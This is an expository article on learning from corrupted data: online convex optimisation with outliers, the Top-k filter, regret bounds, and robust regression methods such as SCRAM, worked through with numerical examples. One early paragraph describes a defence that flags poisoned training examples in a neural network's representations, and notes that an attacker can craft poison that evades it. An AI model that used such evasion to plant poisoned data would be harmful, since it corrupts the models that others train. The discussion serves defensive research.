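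The tests on words and photographs relied on separate clean samples, which were another passage of Sherlock Holmes and about 5,000 more photographs. Real data vary more in some directions than in others, even without outliers, so Dong and colleagues first rescaled the data to make the variance of the uncorrupted points roughly equal in all directions. They learned the scaling from the clean samples. Someone without a clean sample would have to find the scaling some other way.

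The same idea can help find poisoned examples in a neural network's training data. Bahng and Zhang describe a defence by Tran, Li and Madry that takes the network's internal representation of each example and flags examples that lie far out along the directions in which the representations vary most. It works if the poisoned examples form a distinct cluster. A more sophisticated attacker can choose poisoned examples that distort the representation as the network learns it, so they may no longer stand out in any direction.

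## How much does ignoring extreme losses protect an online learner?

The high-dimensional filter goes back over the whole dataset until the data don't vary too much in any direction. An online learner has to decide whether to ignore each loss as it arrives, before seeing later ones. Van Erven and colleagues look for algorithms with low robust regret when at most k of the T rounds are outliers of any size. Below, D is the diameter of the set from which the learner picks its predictions, and G is the largest gradient norm in the uncorrupted rounds.

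If the learner knew G, the problem would be easy. Any gradient longer than G must be an outlier, so the learner could ignore it, and the remaining outliers could do only limited damage. Learners who don't know G usually let the step size adapt to the gradients they have seen. A standard version of online gradient descent uses

ηₜ = D / √(2 Σ ‖gₛ‖²),

where the sum runs over all rounds up to t. After 100 rounds with gradients of norm 1, the step size is about D/14. If the next gradient has norm 1,000, the step size falls to about D/1,400 and never recovers, because no term ever leaves the sum. The regret bound for this method, 2D√(Σ ‖gₛ‖²), jumps from 20D to 2,000D in that one round. AdaGrad, a widely used optimiser, applies a similar rule to each coordinate and has the same weakness.

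### The Top-k filter

van Erven and colleagues put a simple filter in front of an ordinary online algorithm. The filter requires an upper limit k on the number of outliers. It keeps a list of k + 1 numbers, all zero at the start, and repeats these steps:

1. The learner makes its prediction wₜ and receives the gradient gₜ.
2. If ‖gₜ‖ exceeds the smallest number on the list, it replaces that number.
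3. If ‖gₜ‖ is more than twice the smallest number now on the list, the filter drops the round, and the learner repeats its prediction in the next one.
4. Otherwise the filter passes the round to the algorithm, which updates as usual.

The table follows the filter with k = 1 through five rounds.

| Round | Gradient norm | List after step 2 | Twice the smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Dropped |
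| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Passed |
| 3 | 50 | 1, 50 | 2 | Dropped |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 50 | 2 | Passed |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8, 50 | 3.6 | Passed |

The filter drops every non-zero gradient in the first k rounds, including the one from the harmless first round, because the list still contains a zero. The 50 stays on the list but doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on the smallest entry.

The choice of k matters because k + 1 outliers are enough to defeat the filter. If a second gradient of norm 50 arrived in round 6, the list would become 50, 50 and the threshold 100, so the outlier would pass.

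### Why the overhead is proportional to k

Suppose the base algorithm guarantees a regret of at most B(2G) when no gradient is longer than 2G. With the filter in front of it, the robust regret is at most

B(2G) + 4DG(k + 1).

At most k of the k + 1 numbers on the list can come from outliers, so the smallest number is at most G. Every gradient that passes therefore has norm at most 2G, and the base algorithm's regret bound holds for the rounds it receives. Some of those rounds may be outliers with moderate gradients. Leaving them out of the sum raises the regret if the learner had lower loss than the comparator in them, but by at most 2DG each, or 2DGk in total.

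The filter also drops some uncorrupted rounds, each of which adds at most D times its gradient norm to the regret. The factor of 2 in step 3 limits how many it drops. Once it has dropped k + 1 rounds with norms between G/2 and G, every number on the list is above G/2, and from then on the filter drops only norms above G. By the same argument, it drops at most k + 1 rounds with norms between G/4 and G/2, and so on. Together, these uncorrupted rounds add at most D(k + 1)(G + G/2 + G/4 + …) = 2DG(k + 1) to the regret. Without the factor of 2, the filter would drop every round of a sequence of slowly growing uncorrupted gradients, with norms 1, 1.01, 1.02 and so on.

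If the base algorithm is online gradient descent with the adaptive step size above, the robust regret is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

For 10,000 rounds, this is about 200DG with no outliers, 620DG with 100 outliers and 4,300DG with 1,000. As long as k grows no faster than √T, outliers of any size raise only the constant, and the regret still grows like √T.

The learner tolerates fewer outliers when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least μ in every direction. Without outliers, regret grows like (G²/μ) log T. With k outliers, the filter adds a term of order (G²/μ)k, provided the gradients at the comparator are not much larger than G. Regret therefore keeps its logarithmic rate only if there are at most about log T outliers.

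An alternative to the filter is to set up one expert for every possible set of uncorrupted rounds, active only in those rounds, and combine them with a method for "sleeping" experts. There are at least (T/k)ᵏ sets, and regret against N experts grows like √(T log N), so the overhead is of order √(kT log(T/k)). With T = 10,000 and k = 100, this is about 2,100, compared with about 400 for the filter (both in units of DG, ignoring constants in the first). The overhead is larger because k multiplies T inside the square root, whereas the filter only adds a multiple of k. The learner would also have to run at least 10²⁰⁰ experts, and existing methods for combining them require losses within a known range.

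### Why no algorithm can do better in general

The linear dependence on k is unavoidable even if the losses are independent draws from one distribution. Van Erven and colleagues prove this with coin flips. In each round the loss is Gw or −Gw with equal probability, and w must lie between −D/2 and D/2. The adversary picks one sign at random and, among the first k rounds, declares those with the other sign to be outliers. About k/2 of these rounds remain. A comparator at whichever end of the range suits the chosen sign gains GD/2 in each, while the learner, who had to predict before each coin flip, gains nothing on average. The expected robust regret is therefore DGk/4. A filter can't detect the outliers because they are exactly as large as the other gradients.

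A similar construction gives a lower bound for strongly convex losses. In the first k rounds the target jumps at random between the two ends of the range, and afterwards it stays at one end. The adversary declares the early rounds in which the target was at the other end to be outliers, and the robust regret is at least G²k/(16μ). Together with the known lower bounds for clean data, these results show that the best possible rates are √T + k for convex losses and log T + k for strongly convex losses. If a fixed fraction of the rounds are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee that its average robust regret goes to zero.

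Under Huber contamination at rate ε, k is about εT. Averaging the filtered learner's predictions over all rounds gives a single prediction whose expected loss on clean data exceeds the minimum by at most 12DGε plus terms that shrink like 1/√T. As in mean estimation, more data cannot remove the term in ε. For example, suppose the gradient is −G with probability ε, +G with probability ε, and otherwise 0. Either sign could be the contamination, and any prediction has an excess loss of at least DGε/2 in one of the two cases.

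### When the outliers are the extremes of a fixed distribution

In the coin-flip example, the adversary could choose which rounds not to count. Van Erven and colleagues prevent this by defining outliers by their size. They assume the gradients are independent draws from a fixed distribution, unaffected by the learner's predictions, and call a gradient an outlier if its norm exceeds Gₚ, the p-quantile of the norms. With p = 0.95, the longest 5% of gradients are outliers. The learner knows p but not Gₚ.

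The filter for this case estimates Gₚ from the norms of past gradients. As a safety margin it uses a slightly lower quantile, p − uₜ, where

uₜ = √(4p(1 − p) ln T / t) + (2 ln T)/(3t),

and it passes only gradients below the resulting threshold. The margin is there because one enormous outlier could ruin the base algorithm for all later rounds. Its price is that the filter drops some honest gradients just below Gₚ. The probability that a gradient falls in this band shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so the expected number of lost rounds grows only like √T, apart from logarithms. The expected robust regret is at most the base algorithm's bound for pT rounds with gradients up to Gₚ, plus

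DGₚ(4√(2p(1 − p)T ln T) + (13/3)(ln T)² + 3).

For a million rounds and p = 0.95, about 50,000 rounds are outliers, and this overhead is about 5,400DGₚ. The Top-k bound would add about 200,000DG for the same number of outliers.

The method also works when an adversary chooses the labels, as long as the inputs are random. The outliers are then the rounds with the largest inputs. This setting covers logistic regression, and van Erven and colleagues use it to show that the filtered learner converges even when the inputs have such heavy tails that the gradients have infinite variance.

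But heavy tails alone don't require a filter. Liu (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, analyses ordinary online gradient descent and AdaGrad on a bounded set when the gradients contain random noise that averages to zero. If the noise has a finite q-th moment of size σ^q, for some q between 1 and 2, both methods have an expected regret of order GD√T + σDT^(1/q). In the logistic regression example with moments up to order 1.5, Liu's bound on the excess loss falls roughly like T^(−1/3), faster than the filter's T^(−1/6). Liu's result depends on the noise averaging to zero, so it doesn't cover an adversary who makes every outlier push the learner in the same direction. The bounds also hold only on average over many runs, and a single run can do much worse.

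### Predictions without bounds

All of these guarantees contain D, so they are useless when the prediction can be any vector, as in ordinary logistic regression. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) instead look for a bound that depends on the size of the comparator, ‖u‖. They use clean regret rather than robust regret. Their k can be either the number of corrupted rounds or a kind of corruption budget, which is the total size of the changes to the gradients, divided by G.

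On a bounded set, a learner can ignore errors of at most G per round, because they add no more than kDG to the regret. On an unbounded set, the same errors can be disastrous. The standard algorithms work like a gambler who stakes a share of past winnings in every round. This lets them reach distant comparators quickly, but their predictions can grow exponentially if the gradients keep pointing the same way. When Zhang and Cutkosky reversed the sign of the gradient of the loss |w − 1| in 20 of 400 rounds, the prediction moved away from 1 exponentially fast.

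If the learner knows G, Zhang and Cutkosky's algorithm first shortens any longer gradient to length G. The remaining errors can add up to kG times the largest ‖wₜ‖, so the algorithm adds a penalty for large predictions to cancel them. This penalty is a relative of the Huber loss, and its size depends on how far the earlier predictions went. A prediction that sets a new distance record gets a penalty of about kG times its distance, while the t-th prediction at the same distance gets only about 1/t of that. The learner's total penalty is then at least about kG times the largest ‖wₜ‖, while the comparator's total is only about kG‖u‖, apart from logarithmic factors. A fixed penalty of kG‖w‖ in every round would also cancel the errors, but it would raise the comparator's total to TkG‖u‖.

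The resulting regret is of order

‖u‖G(√T + k),

again apart from logarithms and a small constant, and Zhang and Cutkosky prove a matching lower bound. Against the comparator u = 0, the regret stays constant however large k is. If 0 stands for some default action, the learner never does much worse than the default, even when all its feedback is false.

Not knowing G adds a term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k. The learner needs a threshold it can raise over time, and G remains unknown even after the last round. The algorithm doubles its threshold whenever k + 1 gradients have exceeded it. At most k gradients can be longer than 2G, so a threshold that starts low never rises above 4G. The algorithm stores only the threshold and a counter, whereas the Top-k filter stores k + 1 norms.

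While the threshold is too low, the algorithm also shortens honest gradients. Removing a piece of length G can add G‖w‖ to the error in that round, and the learner cannot scale a linear penalty to match because G is unknown. A quadratic penalty ‖w‖² cancels all but at most G²/4 of this error, since G‖w‖ − ‖w‖² never exceeds G²/4, but it adds ‖u‖² for the comparator. This happens in about k rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. For ‖u‖ = 100 and G = 1, the extra term is about 10,000k, compared with 100k when G is known. Zhang and Cutkosky leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

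### Reducing the weight of large losses

The methods so far require an upper limit on the amount of corruption. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, avoid this by changing the loss function. They replace each loss f with

g = −a log(exp(−f/a) + b),

where a and b are positive constants, and run gradient descent on g. The new loss has the same minimum as f, but its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by the weight

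exp(−f/a) / (exp(−f/a) + b).

With a = b = 1, rounds with losses of 0, 1 and 5 have weights of 0.5, 0.27 and 0.007. An outlier's influence falls back towards zero as its loss grows, whereas under the Huber loss it only stops growing. Statisticians call such losses redescending and have used them since the 1970s. They are not convex, so the usual regret proofs do not apply. Barik and colleagues show that their loss is invex, a weaker property that still ensures every local minimum is a global one.

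Their guarantees are for strongly convex losses and compare the learner with the best prediction in each round, which may move over time. If V is the total distance it moves, the robust regret on a bounded set is of order √(VT) + k. On an unbounded set, they combine many copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and ranges, and the bound becomes √(VT) + V + √(T log T) + k. The number of copies grows slightly faster than T, so this version takes a lot of computation.

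The bounds also include a large constant factor, 1 + b exp(B/a), where B is the largest loss in any uncorrupted round. With a = b = 1 and B = 10, this is about 22,000. The factor arises because an uncorrupted round with a large loss also gets almost no weight. Raising a makes the factor smaller, but outliers then keep more of their weight.

Barik and colleagues compared LEARN with plain online gradient descent and two versions of the Top-k filter, one given the true number of outliers, k, and the other given 0.75k. They ran 100,000 rounds of linear regression and 10,000 rounds of classification, and averaged the results over 30 runs. With no outliers, LEARN had clearly the highest regret because it learned slowly at first. As outliers increased, its regret stayed about the same up to k = T^(2/3), or about 2,150 of the 100,000 regression rounds, while the other methods got much worse. When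 a quarter of the rounds were outliers, every method's regret kept growing.

However, none of the outliers were extreme. The false responses in the regression task lay between 0 and 1, well within the range of the uncorrupted ones, and in the classification task the adversary only flipped labels. So the experiments did not test the Top-k filter on the huge gradients it was designed for.

Favouring small losses too strongly can also stall learning. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) studies training on a fixed dataset. At each step, its method samples some data points, ignores those with the highest losses, and updates on a random one of the rest. An earlier method always chose the point with the smallest loss. In the experiments, that earlier method often stalled because the model already fitted the chosen points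 and had little to learn from them. Intermediate cut-offs often did better, especially those close to the true share of clean data. The main convergence guarantee requires that a single solution fits every clean point exactly and that each sample contains more than twice as many points as there are outliers in the whole dataset.

### What came from robust statistics

The Top-k filter is closely related to the trimmed mean. Both rely on having only k outliers, so that at least one of the k + 1 largest values is uncorrupted. Limiting the length of a gradient has much the same effect as using the Huber loss.

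Some error rates from mean estimation also hold in online learning. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, clip each gradient's length at a quantile of the usual gradient lengths, under Huber contamination at a small fixed rate ε. For strongly convex objectives and noise with a finite q-th moment, their predictions settle within a distance of order ε^(1−1/q) of the optimum, the same power of ε as in mean estimation. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, let an adversary inspect the gradients and replace up to k of them. If the noise has a finite variance, the final error contains a term of order √(k/T), which is √ε when k = εT, and no algorithm can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. The corresponding error was of order ε with bounded gradients, and the weaker assumption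 raises it for the same reason as in mean estimation.

These online methods don't use covariance, the basis of the high-dimensional filter. They use the length of a gradient or the size of a loss but ignore direction, so false gradients of ordinary length pass even if they all point the same way. The high-dimensional filter catches such points because it relies on the clean data being stable. An online learner can't rely on that stability when an adversary may also choose the honest losses. Sever, a method that Diakonikolas and others published in 2019, checks gradients for suspicious directions, but it works on a fixed dataset, so it can compute every data point's gradient for the same model and compare them. An online learner gets only one gradient per round, each at a different prediction.

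## What limits robust regression when the inputs are arbitrary?

A learner who ignores large losses can go wrong in linear regression, because a large loss may come from a false response or from a rare input whose response the learner has not yet learned to predict. In each round of online regression, the learner sees an input xₜ, a vector of length at most 1, and predicts a response. The true response is w*·xₜ for some unknown vector w*. In the Huber model of Chen and colleagues, the learner then sees the true response plus ordinary noise, except in corrupted rounds, where the adversary chooses the response but leaves the input unchanged. Clean regret here is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the true responses.

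### Range and noise level

The range R bounds the size of the true responses, and the noise level σ is the spread of the noise around them in uncorrupted data. R can be much larger than σ. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm, where some actions take orders of magnitude more torque than others, though the outcome of each action is fairly predictable.

Moitra (2021), in *Rethinking Robustness*, pictures the lines through a scatter plot that fit the uncorrupted points nearly as well as the best line. If σ is about as large as R, these lines form a wide cone, and corruption can't easily push the fitted line out of it. If σ is much smaller than R, the cone is narrow, and a few corrupted points can make the fit much worse.

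Suppose that every input is 1, the true response is R = 1,000, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the adversary replaces a fraction ε = 0.1 of the responses with −R. Least squares then predicts about 800, so its squared error is about 40,000, or 4ε²R². The median of the responses is off by only about 0.14, for a squared error of about 0.02. If R were a million, the squared error of least squares would be a million times larger, while the median's would stay the same.

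This is why a useful error bound should not grow with R. A larger range only allows false responses farther from the truth, which ought to be easy to recognise. The false responses that are hard to recognise lie within a few σ of the truth.

### Why robust statistics assumes well-spread inputs

Most work on robust regression assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve or are at least hypercontractive. In a common version of this condition, the average of (v·x)⁴ is at most a constant C times the square of the average of (v·x)², for every direction v. A bell curve centred at zero has C = 3. An input that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise needs C = 1/p, so the condition rules out very rare features.

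Under hypercontractivity, a fraction ε of the points contributes at most a share √(Cε) of the total of (v·x)², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With C = 3 and ε = 0.01 this is 17%, so an adversary who controls 1% of the points leaves most of the information about w* intact in every direction. Without hypercontractivity, the input might be non-zero only 1% of the time, and the same adversary could then control every point that carries information about w*.

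*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (2018) assumes hypercontractive inputs and shows with simple examples that some such assumption is necessary when the adversary can alter both inputs and responses. But an online learner can't rely on any such assumption. Its inputs may change over time, an adversary may choose them after studying its past predictions, and its own decisions may affect the data it receives next. Even without an adversary, a feature may be rare and still highly predictive, like an unusual symptom that identifies a disease.

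### Errors that no learner can avoid

When every input is 1, regression is the same problem as estimating the mean of contaminated data. If the noise follows a bell curve, an error of order εσ always remains, so the squared error is of order ε²σ² in every round. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the exact minimum squared error is about 0.02, which the median achieves in the example above. Heavier tails raise the minimum, to order εσ² when the noise is assumed only to have bounded variance.

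Clean regret therefore grows at least like ε²σ²T. In the example, this lower bound is about 20,000 over a million rounds. No algorithm is no-regret in the strict sense when the contamination rate is fixed. The best possible guarantee is regret of order ε²σ²T plus terms that grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls to a level of order ε²σ² instead of to zero.

The slower terms must depend on the range R. Suppose that each of n inputs points along a different coordinate axis, and that w* has one non-zero coordinate, equal to either R or −R. With probability ε, the adversary can corrupt the only response that depends on this coordinate. Even a learner who sees the whole dataset before predicting then can't tell the sign, and its average squared error is at least R²/n in one of the two cases. With R = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this minimum is 100. It shrinks as n grows, so a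 bound that doesn't depend on R can hold only in the long run.

All of this assumes that chance selects the corrupted rounds. If the adversary can choose them, the long-run error grows with R too. Take 100 rounds with no noise, in which 95 inputs are 0 and five are 1, and let w* be either 1,000 or −1,000. The response to an input of 0 is 0 in both cases, so only the other five rounds carry information about w*. An adversary with ε = 0.05 replaces those five responses with 0, so the learner can't tell which w* is true. Whatever it predicts for an input of 1, its squared error there is at least a million in one of the two cases. Averaged over all 100 rounds, that is 50,000, or εR². More data would not help if the proportions stayed the same.

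With random corruption, each of the five informative responses is false with probability 0.05. The chance that most of them are false is about 0.1%, and it falls quickly as more data arrives.

Random selection isn't enough if the adversary can also change the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds in the same proportions, with w* = 1,000. About 47 of the 50 rounds with input 1 stay uncorrupted, with a response of 1,000. The random selection also lets the adversary corrupt about 47 of the rounds with input 0, and the adversary changes each of these to an input of 1 with a response of −1,000. The learner then sees roughly equal numbers of both responses, as it would if w* were −1,000. The error is again of order εR².

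Hypercontractivity rules out both attacks when ε is small, because an input that is non-zero only a fraction ε of the time requires C = 1/ε, which is 20 here. Chen and colleagues also mention work that first cleans the inputs with a standard filter and then uses Huber regression to handle the false responses, but that approach also requires the honest inputs to be well spread.

At ε = 1/2, the task is impossible even with random selection and genuine inputs. Half the responses may follow w₁·x and the other half w₂·x, and as in mean estimation, there is then no way to tell which is correct. With arbitrary inputs, even listing both candidates is computationally hard, with or without noise.

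### Why convex losses fail

The standard remedy for false responses is to choose the w that minimises the sum of h(yₜ − w·xₜ), where h is less sensitive to outliers than squared loss. Statisticians have used the absolute loss for this since the eighteenth century, and the Huber loss is the best-known alternative. Both are convex, so a computer can find the minimum efficiently. Chen and colleagues prove that every convex loss can produce a squared error of order ε³Rσ, even with unlimited data, random corruption and genuine inputs.

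An example with ε = 0.1, R = 1,000 and σ = 1 shows how this happens. The input has one coordinate and, for convenience, the inputs can be large instead of w*. The true w* is 0, but the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all the inputs equal 1, but one in 30,000 equals −1,000. When the adversary can corrupt a round with input 1, it reports a response of 1,001, and it never corrupts rounds with the rare input.

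Under the absolute loss, each point pulls on w with a force equal to the size of its input, however large the error is. Per round, the average forces are as follows:

- The false responses pull w upwards with a force of 0.1.
- The rare inputs pull it back with a force of 1,000 each, but they are so rare that this averages only 0.033.
- The honest responses at input 1 have to supply the remaining 0.067, which they do once w reaches about 0.093.

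An error of 0.093 in w hardly matters when the input is 1, but at an input of −1,000 the prediction is −93 instead of 0, and the squared error is about 8,650. Averaged over all rounds, the squared error is about 0.3. Least squares sets w to its upper limit of 1 and has an average squared error of about 34.

Yet the rare inputs determine w* very precisely. At an input of −1,000, changing w by 0.001 moves the response by σ. Even if the adversary corrupted a random 10% of the rare rounds, the median over all the rare rounds would still give a very accurate estimate. The absolute loss gives the rare rounds too little weight, and squared loss gives too much weight to the outliers.

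The same conflict arises with every other convex loss. The slope of a convex loss never falls as the error grows, so an outlier 1,000 away pulls at least as hard, per unit of input, as any smaller error in the same direction. If a loss gives more weight to the large errors at rare inputs, it gives at least as much extra weight to the outliers. If the loss treats positive and negative errors differently, the adversary may have to report −1,001 instead.

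Without constants, ε³Rσ is 1 in this example and ε²σ² is 0.01. The constant in the general proof is 1/40, so the proof guarantees only that the error is at least 0.025 for every convex loss. But the gap widens as R grows. When R is a million, the lower bound is 25, while an efficient algorithm by Chen and colleagues still achieves 0.01, up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε). The lower bound applies once R is at least σ/ε, which is 10 in this example, and it doesn't cover non-convex losses such as the one in LEARN.

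### When Huber regression works

Huber regression does reach the best possible order of error, ε²σ², when the inputs are well spread. Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, studies datasets with independent inputs from one distribution, where some of the responses are false and may take any value. His analysis relies on two main conditions:

- The inputs satisfy a form of hypercontractivity, with a power slightly above 2 in place of the fourth power.
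- A fixed share of the honest responses lies within the Huber threshold of every prediction that is close to the truth.

For n data points with d independent bell-curve coordinates and bell-curve noise, the typical prediction error is then of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). The first term remains even with clean data, so corruption makes little difference until the number of false responses exceeds about √(dn). With 100 coordinates and 10,000 points, that is about 1,000 false responses, ignoring constants. The second condition is mild, since Chinot shows that it can hold for Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

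The example with rare inputs badly violates the first condition. The fourth-power version of that condition would require C to be about 28,000. Chen and colleagues note that without this condition Huber regression can still achieve an average absolute error of order εσ, but this may be of little use. In the example, the absolute loss has an average absolute error of only about 0.1, because its large errors are too rare to affect that average, but they dominate the squared error.

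### What clean inputs make possible

Chinot also argued that no method could improve on this rate when only the responses are corrupt. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that the argument contains a mistake, because the contamination in the proof also changes the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are clean draws from a bell curve and the adversary gets to replace each response with the same probability ε, the best possible error for large n is of order

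σε / √log(nε²/d),

which goes to zero as n grows, even at a fixed ε. This is consistent with the minimum of ε²σ² above, which comes from a sequence where every input is 1. Bell-curve inputs occasionally take large values, and there a false response of a given size tilts the fitted line less.

In one dimension, the method discards every point whose input is smaller in magnitude than some threshold t, then runs median regression, which minimises the absolute loss, on the rest. The usual trimming discards the largest inputs instead. If nₜ points remain, the error is of order (σ/t)(ε + 1/√nₜ). With a million points, ε = 0.1 and t = 3, about 2,700 points remain, and the error is about 0.04σ instead of 0.1σ, ignoring constants.

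The improvement is small in practice and hard to obtain. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1, it takes about 100 million points to reduce the error by a factor of three, and about 10²⁰ points to reduce it by a factor of six. In high dimensions, nearly all the inputs have about the same length, so the method has to look for large inputs along every direction separately. Ordinary median regression is fast to compute and already reaches an error of σε, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

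The table compares four adversaries for bell-curve inputs and noise, at a small fixed ε.

| What the adversary can do | Best possible error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Replace the noise in a random fraction ε of responses, without regard to the input | Zero |
| See each input and replace its response with probability ε | Zero, but apparently not with a fast algorithm |
| The same, but with a probability that varies with the input and averages ε | Order σε |
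| Replace both input and response with probability ε | Order σε |

The adversary in the third row can target the large inputs that the truncated method relies on. This works like the attack on the five informative rounds but does less damage because bell-curve inputs spread the information more widely.

In oblivious contamination (the first row), the false noise is independent of the input, so the adversary can't imitate a second line. The limit of one half no longer applies, and a learner can recover w* even if most of the responses are false.

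This may take far more data if the algorithm has to be fast. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies bell-curve inputs in d dimensions where a fraction α = 1 − ε of the responses is exactly right. About d/α data points are enough in principle, but the known efficient algorithms need about d/α². With d = 100 and α = 0.01, that is 10,000 points compared with a million.

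Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical query algorithm needs the equivalent of at least √d/α² points, or 100,000 in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof constructs noise whose values lie on a fine grid with spacing proportional to α. This noise is exactly zero often enough to satisfy the assumption, but any algorithm that works with averages can barely distinguish it from an ordinary bell curve. A slow algorithm can exploit the exact zeros by searching for a w that fits many responses perfectly. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that efficient algorithms need d/α² points, but proving this would require different examples, because about √d/α² points are enough to solve the ones they constructed.

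## How can online regression tolerate randomly corrupted responses?

Because convex losses fail, Chen and colleagues use a non-convex method from robust statistics. Moitra presents it as a variant of least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. Least trimmed squares alternates between fitting w to the current set of points by least squares and replacing that set with the points closest to the fit, leaving out a fixed share of the data.

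This method can fail when informative inputs are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 noiseless rounds, 9,500 with input 0 and 500 with input 1, and w* = 1,000. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can corrupt about 50 of the 500 rounds with input 1. It reports −1,000 in each and leaves all other responses unchanged. The first least-squares fit is w = 800, which gives errors of 200 in the honest rounds with input 1, 1,800 in the corrupted ones, and 0 in the rounds with input 0. Discarding the tenth of the data with the largest errors therefore removes all 500 rounds with input 1, and the remaining responses don't depend on w*.

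### A limit on what the fit can ignore

Chen and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much of the input data the fit can ignore in any direction. They give each round a weight aₜ between 0 and 1 and minimise

(1/n) Σ aₜ(yₜ − w·xₜ)²

over both the weights and w, where n is the number of rounds. The length of w can be at most R, and the weights must add up to at least (1 − ε − α)n, where α is a small allowance for chance. The new ingredient is a spectral constraint:

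(1/n) Σ aₜxₜxₜᵀ ⪰ (1 − ε)M − αI, with M = (1/n) Σ xₜxₜᵀ.

M is the covariance matrix of the inputs if their mean is zero, I is the identity matrix, and ⪰ means that the inequality holds along every direction. For a direction v of length 1, it amounts to

(1/n) Σ (1 − aₜ)(v·xₜ)² ≤ ε × (1/n) Σ (v·xₜ)² + α.

So the rounds the fit ignores can account for at most a fraction ε of the total (v·x)², plus the allowance. This constraint keeps the remaining variance large, because a direction in which the inputs hardly vary gives little information about w*. The filter for means instead lowers weights until the remaining variance is small in every direction.

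The constraint in the example lets the fit leave out about 50 of the 500 informative rounds, not counting the allowance. When w = 800, the best permitted choice is to leave out the 50 false ones, and the next fit gives exactly w = 1,000.

The problem is not convex in w and the weights together, but it is convex in each separately. Chen and colleagues call their algorithm SCRAM, short for spectrally regularised alternating minimisation. It starts at w = 0 and repeats two steps:

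1. Keep w fixed and choose the best permitted weights. The objective is linear in the weights, so this is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with matrix inequalities that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.
2. Keep the weights fixed and choose the best w of length at most R, which is weighted least squares.

Neither step can raise the loss, and SCRAM stops when the loss falls by less than a small tolerance. The result may not be the best solution overall.

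### Why random corruption makes the constraint safe

When the corrupted rounds are chosen at random, the constraint is very unlikely to force the fit to keep false responses. A coin flip that doesn't depend on the input decides whether each round is corrupted, so on average the corrupted rounds hold a share ε of the total of (v·x)² in every direction. A matrix version of the law of large numbers shows that the actual share is close to ε in all directions at once. The allowance α has to be of order √(ε log(min(n, d))/n), which is about 0.0007 for ε = 0.1, n = 1,000,000 and d = 100. With high probability, the weights that keep exactly the honest rounds then satisfy the constraint.

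The allowance covers directions with little data. If only one input lies along some axis, its response may be corrupted, but that input adds at most 1/n to the average.

The argument also works when an adversary picks each input after seeing all earlier rounds, because the coin flip comes after the choice of input. It fails if the adversary can choose which rounds to corrupt, because the honest weights may then violate the constraint.

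### Why every stopping point is good

SCRAM may stop at a solution that is not the best one, but Chen and colleagues prove that every stopping point is accurate if ε is below one third. The proof is short if the noise never exceeds σ and n is so large that α and the optimisation tolerance are negligible. Write eₜ = (w* − w)·xₜ for the error of w in round t, and E² for the average of eₜ² over all rounds. At a stopping point, moving w towards w* cannot lower the weighted loss, so

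(1/n) Σ aₜ(yₜ − w·xₜ)eₜ ≤ 0.

The honest and the false rounds contribute to this sum as follows:

- **Honest rounds** contribute at least (1 − 2ε)E² − εσE. Corruption takes away a share ε of E², and by the spectral constraint the weights can remove at most another share ε. The noise averages out over all honest rounds, but the removed rounds may be ones where the noise had an unfavourable sign, which costs up to εσE.
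- **False rounds** can contribute at most εE(E + σ) in absolute value. The semidefinite program could have kept exactly the honest rounds. Since it found its own weights at least as good, the loss it retained on false rounds is no larger than the loss it avoided by dropping honest ones, which is at most ε(E + σ)². The false rounds also hold only a share ε of E², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two facts.

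Together these give (1 − 2ε)E² − εσE ≤ εE(E + σ), and therefore

E ≤ 2εσ/(1 − 3ε).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.29σ, whether R is 10 or a million.

The hard step in any such proof is limiting the damage from honest rounds that are mistakenly left out of the fit. Earlier work on robust regression assumed hypercontractivity, which ensures that no small set of rounds holds much of the total in any direction. SCRAM instead adds the limit as a constraint in the optimisation problem, so its proof needs no assumption about how the inputs are spread. The proof relies on the corruption being random, which ensures that the honest weights satisfy the constraint.

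If the noise has bell-curve tails, the error grows by a factor of √log(1/ε). When the tails are heavier, Chen and colleagues treat the largest noise values as further corruption. If the noise has a finite q-th moment for some q > 1, the error is of order σε^(1−1/q), which has the same power of ε as in mean estimation.

### Contamination rates above one third

Beyond ε = 1/3, SCRAM can get stuck at a wrong answer. An example adapted from Chen and colleagues has 100 rounds in which every input is 1. Sixty honest responses equal 3 and 40 false ones equal 0, so w* = 3 and ε = 0.4. From its starting point w = 0, SCRAM proceeds as follows:

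- The false responses fit perfectly, so SCRAM drops as many honest rounds as it can, which is 40.
- The weighted least-squares fit to the remaining 40 zeros and 20 threes is w = 1.
- The false responses are now off by 1 and the honest ones by 2, so SCRAM drops 40 honest rounds again and stays at w = 1.

If only 30 responses were false, the first fit would be 40 × 3/70 = 1.71. The honest responses would then be closer to the fit than the false ones, so SCRAM would drop the false ones and the next fit would be exactly 3.

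The alternating search is at fault for getting stuck at w = 1, where the loss is 1.2 per round, because the true solution has a loss of zero. For contamination rates of 0.3 and above, Chen and colleagues replace this search with a sum-of-squares relaxation, which turns a hard polynomial problem into a larger but solvable one.

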